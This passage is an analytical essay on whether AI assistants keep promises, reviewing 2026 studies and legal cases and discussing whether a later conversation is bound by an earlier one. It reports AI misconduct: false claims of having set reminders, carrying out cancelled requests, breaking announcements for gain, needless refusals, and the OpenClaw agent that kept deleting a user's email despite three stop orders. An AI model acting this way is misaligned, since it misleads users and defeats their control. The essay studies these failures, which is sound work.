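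Franklin-Hall suggests an approach that Joan could use here. She can imagine Alan as he was before his illness, watching his present life and knowing that he is about to live it, and ask what he would want. If she is confident that he would say "For heaven's sake, find me somewhere nice", she has good reason to think that he never meant the promise to cover this situation. But an imagined release is only evidence of what he meant, and she may believe that he would have held her to her word. Even then, the gas may justify moving him. She would be breaking her promise for a good reason, and should make up for it as far as she can, perhaps by choosing a home close enough to visit every day.

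## AI assistants that promise to act later: what the experiments found

The assistant that promised on Monday to go through a grant applicant's budget on Thursday could not keep its promise, because Thursday's conversation included nothing from Monday's. But AI systems also fail to keep promises they could have kept, sometimes while the promise is still in the text they are processing. In 2026 several research groups measured how often this happens. The causes differ, and fixing one failure can make another more common.

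### Promises that nothing could carry out

A chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it may still reply, "I will remind you tomorrow." Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, define an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn when nothing in the system's tools or set-up can carry it out. A turn is everything the system does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user. Whether a promise is empty depends only on how the deployer has set up the system, so researchers can identify an empty commitment without waiting to see whether the system acts.

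A promise can be empty because the system lacks the tool it needs, as when a system without email offers to email a summary. It can also be empty because the system will not be running when it needs to act, or because the promise depends on someone the system cannot contact, as in "A colleague will call you back". The promise about the budget was empty if the assistant had no memory that would last until Thursday.

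Tang and colleagues also count two related failures. In a false action claim, the system reports "Reminder set for 9 am" but hasn't set one. In an unanchored promise, the system has a reminder tool and promises a reminder, but never calls the tool.

The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests: 93 for reminders, and 50 each to watch for an event, arrange a callback, deliver something later, and remember something for the next conversation. They tested the requests in five set-ups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools, such as a clock and a document search, which do nothing once the turn ends. The other three each added one ability to these basic tools: scheduling, memory across conversations, or passing a request to a human team. In half the runs, the instructions stated what the model could do between turns. In the other half, they left this out, which is how companies usually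 set up such systems.

Four small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no information about their set-up. They made an empty promise in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have done something they had not in the other 8.7%. Ministral 3 14B had the highest failure rate, at 59.7%, and Qwen3.5 9B had the lowest, at 35.5%. In 41.2% of replies, the four models openly declined the request or explained how the user could arrange it themselves.

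The overall failure rate of 45.9% depends heavily on the mix of requests. Models failed on 82.0% of requests to remember something for next time, but on only 18.8% of requests to watch for an event. The researchers wrote about half the requests from templates, including almost all the memory requests. They also searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for real requests, but none passed their review because people had mostly asked chatbots to produce text rather than to act later. On requests adapted from real voice-assistant commands, the failure rate was 26.2%. The automatic checker also flagged some replies that human annotators thought acceptable. If all such flags were false alarms, the overall failure rate would still be at least 31.5%.

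A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of replies under the same conditions and openly declined in 81.6%. It made no false action claims in its 5,860 replies across the study. The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled the replies, including its own, and could reason briefly before answering, while the small models could not. Still, these advantages seem unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

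### What the remedies cost

Giving the small models a scheduler reduced their failure rate to 14.8%, simply because they could now keep many of their promises. Giving them memory reduced it less, to 28.8%. With memory, about one reply in ten included a false claim that the system had saved a preference.

Tang and colleagues then tested three remedies that don't change the tools. The first and simplest adds a few facts to the instructions, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." The second also tells the model never to promise a later action without scheduling it, and to say plainly when no tool can do what the user asks. The third runs the checker on every finished reply and has the model rewrite any reply that fails.

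| Remedy | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 points | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give orders | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Orders nearly eliminated failures when the model had no tools, but they also led models with a scheduler to refuse needlessly, turning down reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting replies resulted in fewer failures and fewer needless refusals, though it requires an extra pass over every reply.

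None of the three reliably got the models to use the scheduler. A rewritten reply no longer misleads the user, but she still has no reminder. Even GPT-6.1 Sol left 1.2% of its commitments unanchored when it had a scheduler, compared with 7.6% for the small models. These figures exclude replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time of the reminder.

### Promises dropped with the text still in view

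AI assistants sometimes also break promises when they have the right tool and the promise is still in their context window. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated office chat in which several coworkers share one assistant. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a meeting room once the agenda is final. The assistant agrees, in words the researchers wrote in advance so that every model starts from the same promise. The coworkers then chat and ask the assistant for other things until an automatic message announces that the agenda is final. The assistant should then book the room, unless Alice or someone she has put in charge has cancelled the request.

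The second column of this table shows how often models dropped a promise that nobody had cancelled. The third column shows how often they carried out a promise after a valid cancellation, and the last column shows how often that happened when the model kept a list of its own promises. The figures are for runs in which the instructions did not mention who may cancel a request.

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Carried out a cancelled promise | The same, with its own list |
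|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 32% | 24% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 21% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 0% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 53% | 4% |

Wei and colleagues warn that one type of task inflates the second column. In that task, the assistant was told to post an announcement but wasn't given the text. Three of the models, including gpt-6.1-sol, sensibly asked for the text instead of posting, which counted as a dropped promise. Because the reported results cover six types of task, this one could account for all of gpt-6.1-sol's 17%, but not for most of Llama's 64%.

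The two models that dropped the fewest promises were also the most likely to carry out cancelled ones. When Alice herself cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", then booked the room a few turns later. It did something like this in 69% of the episodes where the requester cancelled directly. It may therefore drop few promises partly because it tends to carry on whatever happens.

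Larger models usually kept track of cancellations but accepted them from the wrong people. When an ordinary colleague told the assistant not to book Alice's room, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. When Alice's manager did, the rates were 97% and 100%. After the researchers added a paragraph explaining who may cancel a request, both models usually checked with the person who made it.

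### A list of promises the agent keeps itself

One obvious remedy is to keep a written record. Wei and colleagues first tried one that they maintained themselves and showed to the model at every turn. It listed each open promise and the person it was for, but not cancellations. This made models less likely to drop a promise on a colleague's word, but some became worse at respecting real cancellations. Gemma's rate of carrying out cancelled promises rose from 53% to 74%, because the record still listed Alice's request as open after she had withdrawn it. Adding cancellations to the record lowered the rate to 32%.

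The researchers then gave the models two tools for keeping their own ledger, one to record a promise and one to change its status to released, done or on hold. The models saw this ledger after every message. With it, most models almost stopped carrying out cancelled promises, as the table shows. The exception was Llama, which recorded 97% of the valid cancellations but often carried out the cancelled promises anyway.

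The ledger also preserved mistakes. When the instructions did not explain who may cancel a promise, the models recorded an unauthorised cancellation as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. They then dropped more promises than without a ledger. For Gemma, the share of promises dropped because of an unauthorised cancellation rose from 11% to 55%, after subtracting the promises it dropped anyway.

The ledger worked best when combined with the paragraph about who may cancel. gpt-6-luna handled 49% of episodes correctly with the paragraph alone and 83% with both. The other four models improved by four to ten points, which is too little to rule out chance.

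### A simulated week of errands

Randy knew about his errand but didn't think of it as he passed the shop. He needed what psychologists call prospective memory, the ability to remember to carry out an intention at the right moment while busy with something else. In *PM-Bench*, Liu and Gabriel (2026) tested this ability in AI agents by adapting Virtual Week, a board-game-like test that psychologists use to study how ageing and illness affect prospective memory.

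The agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any of its 81 pending tasks is due. Some tasks have a set time, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00, and others depend on an event, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens. The agent must ask to see the clock, its email and nine other sources of information. The menu of actions includes decoys, and during the week some tasks move, change or disappear.

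Counting only completed tasks would reward an agent that did everything on the menu at every step. Liu and Gabriel therefore use a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × correct actions ÷ (2 × correct actions + wrong actions + missed tasks)

An agent that did 50 of the 81 tasks on time, missed the other 31 and took 20 wrong actions would score 100 ÷ 151, or about 66%.

The researchers tested eight models in eight configurations. The best configuration, which let the agent switch on a periodic prompt to check for new information, averaged 65.1% across all eight models. The paper's abstract gives this as the score of an agent based on GPT-5.4, but the detailed results show that GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that configuration. Several much smaller models lowered the average.

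A to-do list raised the average slightly, from 60.0% to 62.8%, and reduced wrong actions across all the models from 199 to 134. When the program prompted the agents every 30 simulated minutes, they caught more of the tasks that required checking the clock or a message, but they took 489 wrong actions and their average fell to 57.8%. Teams made up of a coordinating agent and three assistants looked up information 1,661 times, compared with 106 for single agents without extra help, but averaged only 45.2%.

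Some of the hardest tasks resembled ordinary promises. Even in the best configuration for each kind, agents completed only half of the tasks they had learned about on an earlier day and 47.2% of the tasks that someone had later changed. When the signal to act came from something other than the clock, such as a message they had to think of checking, every configuration completed less than 17% of tasks.

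Scores have since improved for some models. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that stores unfinished intentions separately from the general record of past events. Each intention is linked to the messages it came from. At each step, the system decides whether to act, look for more information or wait. It removes a one-off intention from the list after carrying it out. On the same simulated week, the system raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 52% without a memory system to 76%, and GPT-4o's from 48% to 70%.

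The GPT-4o result is the better test of this design, because the Claude version also received feedback from the scoring program after each simulated day. Some of Claude's improvement may therefore come from learning from its mistakes during the week. Neither score beats the 79.1% that GPT-5.4 had already reached without this system. By late 2026 newer models had overtaken all the models in both papers, so the results don't show how well the strongest agents would do.

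Bei and colleagues also show why recalling an intention is not enough. In one example, the agent has to call an insurance desk at a set time. When something related came up before then, two rival memory systems retrieved the plan and proposed calling at once. Someone then cancelled the call, but one of the two systems later proposed it again. People sometimes make similar mistakes, such as taking a second dose of medicine because the bottle reminds them of an intention they have already carried out.

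### An instruction lost while clearing an inbox

In all these experiments the relevant message was still available to the agent. In February 2026, however, an agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, after an instruction seems to have dropped out of its context. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can connect to services such as email. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in a second inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction (replacing the context with a summary), and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction".

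The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 p.m. she asked it what it was doing, and that she told it to stop three times over the next three minutes while it continued. She then ran to the computer and shut it down. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that she lost her entire inbox, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

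Yue herself blamed compaction. That explains why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why it continued after she told it to stop, since she sent those messages after the deletions had begun. She also said she had tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and might have missed one.

Later experiments make Yue's diagnosis more plausible. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested what happens to instructions about how an agent should do a task, using an example almost identical to hers. In real coding sessions, no compaction method tested kept more than 28.6% of such instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction dropped rules about how to work and what not to touch six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover those descriptions by rereading its files, but a rule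 that the user typed into the chat may exist nowhere else. Scores on standard tests hardly changed when the researchers forced earlier compaction, so those tests would not reveal the problem.

Yue doesn't say in her account whether the agent agreed to her instruction. If it did, compaction could have removed its reply too.

Afterwards the agent did make a promise. Windows Central reports that it admitted breaking Yue's instruction, apologised, wrote a rule into its memory file that it must get approval before acting, and ended with "It won't happen again." Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that the contents of this file survive compaction. The new promise was therefore more likely to last than an instruction left in the chat, although Llama's ledger showed that a model can have a written record and still not act on it.

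### Promises broken for gain

An agent may also break a promise because it benefits from doing so. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games where players announce what they will do and then choose privately. In one game, players who volunteer get nothing and the others get a dollar each, but everyone loses five dollars if nobody volunteers. A model that has announced it will volunteer can gain a dollar by backing out if someone else volunteers.

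The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The announcement was in the same short prompt that asked for the decision, so it had not been forgotten. Models departed from their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense.

These were promises only in a limited sense. The researchers wrote the announcements so that every model would face the same choices, and they told the models to maximise their payout. They also tested every possible combination of announcements. A player that ignored its own announcement would therefore depart from it about half the time in the three games with two options, and about five times in six in the three games with six options. The average of these rates is about two-thirds, higher than the 56.6% the researchers observed. GPT-5-mini's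 rate was 66.7%, the rate expected of a player that ignored its announcements.

The models' written reasoning fits this interpretation. Shi and colleagues had another model rate the reasoning in 20,428 cases where a model departed from its announcement, and most of it showed little or no recognition that a promise was being broken. This is weak evidence of why the models chose as they did, because the prompt asked only for brief reasoning. But it suggests that many of the models were looking for the highest payout without considering the announcement, rather than weighing the promise and deciding to break it.

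### The nearest human cases

| Failure | Nearest human case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Empty commitment | Martin, who can't form lasting memories, tells Claire he will visit on Sunday and writes nothing down | Martin has a notebook he could use, but a chatbot without tools has nothing that could carry the promise forward |
| Promise made without calling the available tool | Randy agrees to stop at the shop and sets no alarm | Randy might still remember when he sees the shop, but without the tool nothing will start the chatbot at the right time |
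| Promise dropped while still in context | Randy drives past the shop | Randy wasn't thinking of his promise, whereas the model's promise was in the text it was processing |
| Cancelled promise carried out | Ruth arrives at seven although Daniel rang to say that his sister would take him | Ruth would have had to forget the call, but the model still had the cancellation in its context |
| Delayed task missed | Ruth forgets on Thursday that she promised Daniel a lift | Ruth can notice the time without trying, but the agent knows it only if it checks the clock |
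| Instruction lost in compaction | Anna's accident erases her memory of promising Peter a room | Anna knows that two years are missing and can ask about them, but a summary may give no sign that anything is missing |
| Promise broken for gain | A taxi driver leaves Daniel waiting because she has found a better fare | The driver gave her own word, but researchers wrote the models' announcements and told them to maximise their payout |

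## A new conversation asked to keep an old promise: does the analogy hold?

Miriam wants the council to close the street outside her daughter's school to cars. On Monday she plans her proposal with a chat assistant, and together they list three objections councillors are likely to raise: ambulances would take longer, traffic would move to the next street, and shops would lose trade. The assistant's last message ends, "When your draft arrives on Friday, I'll check it against all three." On Friday afternoon, with the proposal due by five, she opens a new conversation, pastes in her text and writes, "Here's the draft."

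A new instance of the same model now has to reply, and the information available to it depends on the product and on Miriam. There may be no record of Monday's conversation. Perhaps the product saved the conversation and gave the model a search tool that it doesn't use. Miriam may mention the promise without being able to prove it. Or the product may have copied Monday's last message into the context window. If the reply contains only a few remarks about her prose, she will submit the proposal and find out at the meeting that it doesn't mention ambulances.

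### The argument from forgetting

The human cases suggest a short argument that the promise binds the Friday instance:

1. Forgetting a promise does not cancel it.
2. The Friday instance stands to the Monday instance as a forgetful person stands to her earlier self.
3. So the Monday instance's promise binds the Friday instance.

The argument assumes that a chat assistant can make a promise. Many people doubt this because they doubt that a language model intends anything or understands that it is taking on a duty. If they are right, the assistant had no duty even on Monday, and memory makes no difference. We have to suppose that there was a promise to see how a gap in memory affects the duty to keep it.

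The first premise holds for Ruth, who forgot to return Daniel's book but could have taken it to him as soon as he rang. It is weaker where no reminder would help, as in George's last years. Anyone who accepts the access principle will deny it where the promisor has no way of finding out about the promise. But the Friday instance is easy to remind. If Miriam pastes in Monday's message, it can check the draft within a minute. That makes it more like Ruth than George, so most of the doubt is about the second premise.

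### Is the Friday instance like someone who forgot?

Ruth knew about her promise on Monday and had lost track of it by Friday, but if the product carries nothing over between conversations, the Friday instance never knew about the promise. Saying it forgot is like saying that a temp who started work on Friday forgot Monday's meeting. A defender of the argument can reply that this assumes what is in dispute, since the promisor may be something that existed on both days, such as the model. She can also point to Anna, who still owed Peter the room after her accident erased all memory of the promise. The two instances have the same weights, and so the same general knowledge and manner, which is arguably more than Anna shared with her earlier self.

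But if shared weights were enough to carry a promise over, every instance with those weights would be bound by it. While one instance reads Miriam's draft, thousands of others are helping strangers with recipes and tax forms, and none of them owes her anything. The defender needs a narrower rule, perhaps that a promise to Miriam binds whichever instance she is using. That is a sensible rule for a service that wants to treat its customers well, but we don't need a rule like it to explain why Ruth is bound.

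The Friday instance also had no chance to guard against forgetting, whereas Randy could have set an alarm when his wife rang. This is a good reason not to blame the instance, but it doesn't show that the instance has no duty, since Peter's claim on Anna didn't depend on whether she could have prevented her amnesia. The Monday instance could have taken a precaution that needs no memory feature, by telling Miriam to copy the three objections and paste them in with her draft.

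Ruth might have remembered, but an assistant without memory could not. Monday's promise therefore resembles the one Martin makes at Claire's bedside when he writes nothing down. But Martin knows about his condition, and Tang and colleagues note that companies seldom tell a model about its own. The Monday instance may be more like Martin before anyone has told him about his memory, sincere but mistaken, though that ignorance does not excuse the company that set up the assistant.

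A company decided what Miriam's assistant would keep, whereas nobody designed Ruth's memory. A hotel manager might similarly decide to shred the reception desk's message book every midnight. At eleven the night clerk promises a guest a wake-up call at six. The morning clerk arrives at five, finds no message and lets the guest sleep. The shredding didn't cancel the promise, just as Martin's nephew didn't cancel the visit to Claire by tearing out the page. But the guest should complain to the manager, and it would be unfair to blame the morning clerk.

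Sometimes the user has switched memory off herself. If Miriam did this last month because she didn't want the company to keep her conversations, she has less reason to complain on Friday. She can still object to what the assistant told her on Monday, because the company could have made the model take her setting into account.

If an AI instance on Friday fails to keep a promise made on Monday, it deserves much less blame than an ordinary forgetful person would, and often none. Whether it has a duty to keep the promise depends on whether whatever made the promise still exists on Friday.

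### One promisor or two

David Chalmers, who with Andy Clark invented Otto and his notebook, has also asked what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) lists the candidates he considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of the model, and a thread. If the promisor is the model, Miriam dealt with the same one on both days. But so did every other user, and the promise to her would lapse if the company switched to a new model on Wednesday. Hardware is a worse candidate because a company may send successive messages in one conversation to different servers, so the promisor could change before the conversation ended.

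In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers the view that we talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". On this view, Miriam seems to have talked to one entity on Monday and another on Friday, at least if nothing carried over. A product that feeds Monday's messages into Friday's conversation might join the two conversations into a single thread.

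Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, sets a higher standard. To remain the same interlocutor, a system must keep its memories, goals and role across gaps, carry corrections forward, and stay stable in its style and views. Natangelo argues that current systems fail this test even with memory features, which only put stored notes back into the prompt. That may be right about identity, but keeping a promise seems to require less. Martin keeps his promise to Claire by reading a note, and she would not say that a different man had come to visit her.

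One could also count assistants by persona, the character that a company gives its assistant. Miriam would then have dealt with the same assistant on both days. But an assistant can lose its persona without the user noticing. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes experiments in which an agent could resume an apparently normal conversation while identifying itself as the underlying model instead of the persona. The experiments covered one model family in one set-up, so it is unclear how common this is.

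If the two instances count as one promisor, the argument from forgetting succeeds. Miriam hasn't released the assistant, so on Friday it still owes her the check, and it breaks its promise if it only comments on her prose. If no record exists, it has a complete excuse. Someone who thinks duties depend on the available evidence will say instead that the duty is suspended until Miriam mentions the promise. If Monday's message is in the context window, neither the excuse nor the suspension applies. The assistant should apologize for its own failure: "I said I would check those objections, and I didn't."

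If the Monday and Friday instances count as two agents, the second premise is false, and Monday's message was a promise about what another agent would do. Tang and colleagues cite a standard result in the theory of commitments that one agent cannot directly commit another. The Friday instance has therefore promised Miriam nothing, so it can't break a promise to her.

The new instance may still have to check the draft. The morning clerk never promised anyone a wake-up call, but if he finds the night clerk's note at half past five, he should ring the guest at six because he works for the hotel that agreed to do it. Likewise, an instance that learns of Monday's promise should check the draft, because the company deployed it to help Miriam and she was counting on this help. If it tells her that it will, it makes a promise of its own. If something has gone wrong, it can apologise on behalf of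 the service, as the clerk would for the hotel.

The two conclusions differ even more when the promise was foolish. Suppose the Monday instance promised to praise the draft regardless of its quality. If the Monday and Friday instances are the same promisor, Miriam has some claim to the praise, though the duty not to mislead her probably outweighs it. If they are not, the Friday instance need only consider what would help her, and false praise wouldn't help.

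### What Miriam should have heard on Monday

If no record will survive, something has gone wrong by Monday evening, four days before the draft arrives.

Yet the assistant could have kept this promise even without a memory feature. Tang and colleagues put promises such as "once you send the file, I'll review it" in a separate class, because the system runs again when the user writes. If Miriam had pasted her draft underneath Monday's exchange, the three objections would have been in the context window. She opened a new conversation because nobody had told her that it mattered. The assistant could have told her on Monday, "Please paste the draft here, because I won't be able to see this conversation from a new one."

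*ASSERT* (2026), which sets out a method for auditing AI systems, classifies a misstatement about a system's own memory as false self-presentation. Under this method, a timely, specific and consistent hedge can keep a reply from counting as a commitment. Small print about the assistant making mistakes is too general to help Miriam, and an explanation on Friday comes too late. A warning on Monday would also do little good if the assistant then wrote, "Don't worry, I've got all three."

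Chatbot products differ in what they carry over from earlier conversations, and changing the settings can change what a product carries over. Even if everyone knows that chatbots forget, it is unreasonable to expect Miriam to work out what hers remembers when the company already knows.

A more serious objection is that a warning leaves Miriam to do the remembering. She may forget to copy the objections, and people stop reading a warning that appears under every message. If the company can show Monday's promise to Friday's instance, doing so helps her more than a warning does. If the product did save Monday's conversation, there was little wrong with making the promise, and the fault lies in whatever kept the record from influencing Friday's reply.

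Failing to give a warning is therefore the main fault when no record survives, and a smaller one when a usable record does. It is hard to blame the Monday instance for this failure if the company gave the model no information about its memory.

### Who answers for the promise

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought return flights from Vancouver to Toronto for $1,630.36 and applied in time. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded claims made after travel.

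In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers (2024), who decided the case for a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for all the information there, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another.

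Moffatt's claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which requires that a business carelessly gives misleading information to someone it owes a duty of care, and that the person reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result. Rivers therefore didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had made a promise that bound the airline. But he set the damages at the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. This came to $650.88 before interest and fees, so the airline paid about as much as it would have if it had honored what the chatbot said.

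Miriam could make a similar complaint. Monday's message implied that the assistant would be able to use the three objections on Friday, and the company was in a position to know whether that was true. She would find it harder to show a loss, because a postponed decision about a street has no obvious price. The Air Canada ruling is also a weak precedent for cases about memory, because the chatbot gave wrong information from the start rather than forgetting something. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message sent to other legal scholars five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

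A Chinese court has ruled on a chatbot's promise. The lawyer Ivy Liang recounts that in June 2025 an AI app invented a university campus, insisted that it existed, promised the user 100,000 yuan if this was wrong and invited him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued, and lost in January 2026. Sixth Tone reports that the court found that an AI system lacks the legal status to make binding expressions of intent, and that the developer had not authorised this one to make any on the company's behalf. Liang adds that Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault, and that providers need to give users clear warnings.

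These decisions conflict less than they seem to. Neither holds the chatbot itself responsible. Air Canada had to pay because it had been careless with information about its own fares, whereas the developer in Hangzhou did not, because it had never authorised its app to offer anyone money. A promise about what an assistant will do on Friday is closer to the fare information, because it describes the company's own service.

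Some businesses honour what their software tells customers without being sued. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention a company head who honoured prices that his software had wrongly quoted. They argue that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that directly applying the law on human agents is not the best way to manage them. Penalties and incentives that work on an employee may not affect a program, but they can still influence the company that runs it.

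Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, give a further reason not to look to the model. A language model without external memory has no history of its own. If it gives harmful advice in one session, it doesn't remember doing so in the next and has no commitment to put it right. They therefore call the claim that a model has promised not to do something again "technically empty" and regard statelessness as a conceptual barrier to treating the model as a stable subject of responsibility.

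This is convincing about a model on its own, but less so about a product with a memory, such as the OpenClaw agent that wrote a rule into its memory file after deleting Summer Yue's email. Bertina and Shakeri would attribute any such stability to the surrounding system, and that is enough for Miriam's purposes. They worry more that responsibility then spreads across developers, designers and operators until each can blame the others. It need not spread far in her case, because one company offered her the assistant, decided how much of Monday's conversation Friday's instance could see, and could have included that decision in the model's instructions. Even if the company rents the model from another, it made those choices itself.

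### An opinion from a "court" for AI agents

Attorneys at Claw, an online forum that presents itself as a court for AI agents, has considered almost exactly Miriam's problem. It invites arguments through Moltbook, a discussion site for agents that opened in January 2026. *In re Agent Memory Obligations* (Deepcurrent, 2026) asks whether an agent that keeps no memory between sessions can be bound by commitments from an earlier one. The opinion has no legal force and describes itself as advisory. The forum's *Court Advocate* states that Attorneys at Claw is neither a court nor a law firm, and lists "simulation, and entertainment" among the purposes of its opinions.

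It is also uncertain who wrote the opinion. It carries agents' names and draws on 95 comments that participants submitted over three days in May. But people create the agents on Moltbook, usually give them simple personalities and direct them to join (Fortune, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* suggests that some owners let their agents post about whatever they want while others supply the exact words, and warns that a human may have initiated any particularly interesting post. The opinion is therefore poor evidence of how AI systems regard their promises, though its arguments may still be good.

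It divides failures into three states. In "amnesia", no record of the commitment survives, and the deployer is responsible because it chose that design. In "negligence", a record survives but the agent doesn't read it, and the deployer is mainly responsible because it made the check optional. In "character", the agent reads the record and declines to honour the commitment, so the instance bears most of the responsibility and the deployer some.

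An agent with access to earlier records must consult them before it acts inconsistently with them, and must disclose which records it cannot reach. In all three states, the person who relied on the commitment can demand a clear explanation of the limitation and reasonable steps to reduce the harm. The exception is a commitment that the agent expressly limits to the current session when making it, as in "For this session, I will…". An agent that makes a general commitment and only later mentions its lack of memory does not qualify for this exception.

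For everything else, Deepcurrent looks for signs that a commitment was meant to last, such as words about the future or a user indicating that she will rely on it. Sharpworth, another of the forum's judges, dissents because deployers can't know in advance how someone will later weigh such signs, and would have based the decision mainly on the session limit. Miriam's case is easy on either approach, because the promise mentioned Friday and contained no limit. A promise limited to Monday's session would have been useless to her unless the assistant had also told her to come back to the same conversation.

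The opinion's best argument is that a company can't use its system's inability as a defence when it chose the design that caused it. Deepcurrent draws a comparison with corporations and the executors of a will, who can answer for an obligation under the law when the original person can't. But the opinion is too hasty in concluding that the commitment itself passes to the deployer. George's promise to visit Frank did not pass to Helen when he could no longer keep it. The company differs from Helen because it put the assistant in front of Miriam and set it up to invite her trust. That is enough reason to make the company explain the failure and help repair it, whether or not it has inherited a promise.

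Deepcurrent also calls an agent's failure to check its records a choice. Randy did not choose to drive past the shop, and a model that replies without first producing a search request has not obviously chosen anything either. The claim that this is the most common failure is even weaker. It rests on one participant's count of its own lapses, roughly 23% of the earlier commitments it came across. The opinion doesn't explain how the participant counted them.

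### What each Friday calls for

"The company" here is the deployer. Some duties of the Friday instance exist only for readers who count the two instances as one promisor.

| On Friday | Duty | Breach | Blame | Remaining duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record exists | The company had to warn Miriam on Monday. The instance must do the check only if there is one promisor, and perhaps not even then | By the company on Monday, and by the instance if it had a duty | The company | The company owes an explanation and any help that is still useful |
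| A record exists but the instance doesn't consult it | The company must make the record easy to find. The instance must look if it has a tool and a reason to | By the company if its design hid the record, and by the instance if it had a reason to look | Mostly the company | The company owes an explanation, and the instance a late check |
| Miriam reports the promise without proof | The instance must take her word and do the check | None on Friday, if it does | Nobody for Friday, but the company for any missing warning on Monday | The instance should tell her that it can't see Monday's conversation |
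| The record is in view | The instance must do the check | By the instance, if it ignores the record | The instance, if a model can deserve blame, and the company for a fault it could have prevented | The instance owes the check at once and an apology |

Without a record, the instance can't work out on its own which three objections Miriam means. If she comes back to complain, it should tell her it can't access Monday's conversation, avoid guessing what happened there, and offer to do the check while there is still time. If she has already paid someone to repair the proposal, she has much the same claim against the company as Daniel had against Ruth for his thirty pounds.

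A saved record may be no more useful than a lost one if nothing retrieves it. Natangelo describes a user who mentions a food allergy in one session and plans meals in a later one, where the product has stored the allergy but doesn't retrieve it. In Miriam's case, the words "Here's the draft" suggest that she has discussed it before, so an instance with a search tool has some reason to look. Without a cue like that, the instance is like Ruth with an unread reminder on her phone. It could find the promise but has no particular reason to look for it. Searching every old conversation before every reply would be slow and would bring up matters that users may prefer to leave alone. The product could avoid most of these problems by showing the model a short list of open promises at the start of each conversation.

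An instance that has been shown the promise can't use its lack of memory as an excuse for ignoring it. Readers who treat the earlier and current instances as one promisor will say that it has broken its word, and those who treat them as two will say that it has failed to do its job. Blaming the instance may do little good, because the conversation will end and the next instance won't learn from the criticism. The company can learn from it by testing whether its assistant acts on the promises it has been shown.

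Miriam may have no record of the promise. She writes, "On Monday you promised to check this against three objections." If the instance replies "Yes, I remember", it misrepresents its memory, but it has no basis for denying the promise either. Anna could take a friend's word about a lift to the station, and checking a draft takes even less effort. The assistant would do it for anyone who asked, so it hardly matters whether Miriam's report is true. It only needs to ask her what the objections were.

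The lack of proof matters more when a user cites an earlier promise to get something the assistant would otherwise refuse. One user may write that on Monday the assistant promised him a colleague's home address, and another that it promised him a refund of four hundred pounds. Anyone can invent an earlier conversation, and an instance without records is in the same position as Anna when a near stranger tells her a story about the two years she lost. No promise could justify giving out the address, so the instance doesn't need to find out whether one was made. But a genuine promise of a refund might give the customer a claim on the company.

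Wei and colleagues treat a second-hand report that someone has cancelled a request as evidence that doesn't itself cancel the request. They say the assistant should check with the person who made the request. When the models had no instructions about who may cancel, even the best one checked in only 44% of runs. In the refund case, the customer reporting the promise is also the person the assistant supposedly made it to, so asking him again adds little. The instance has to look in saved conversations or pass the question to the company's staff.

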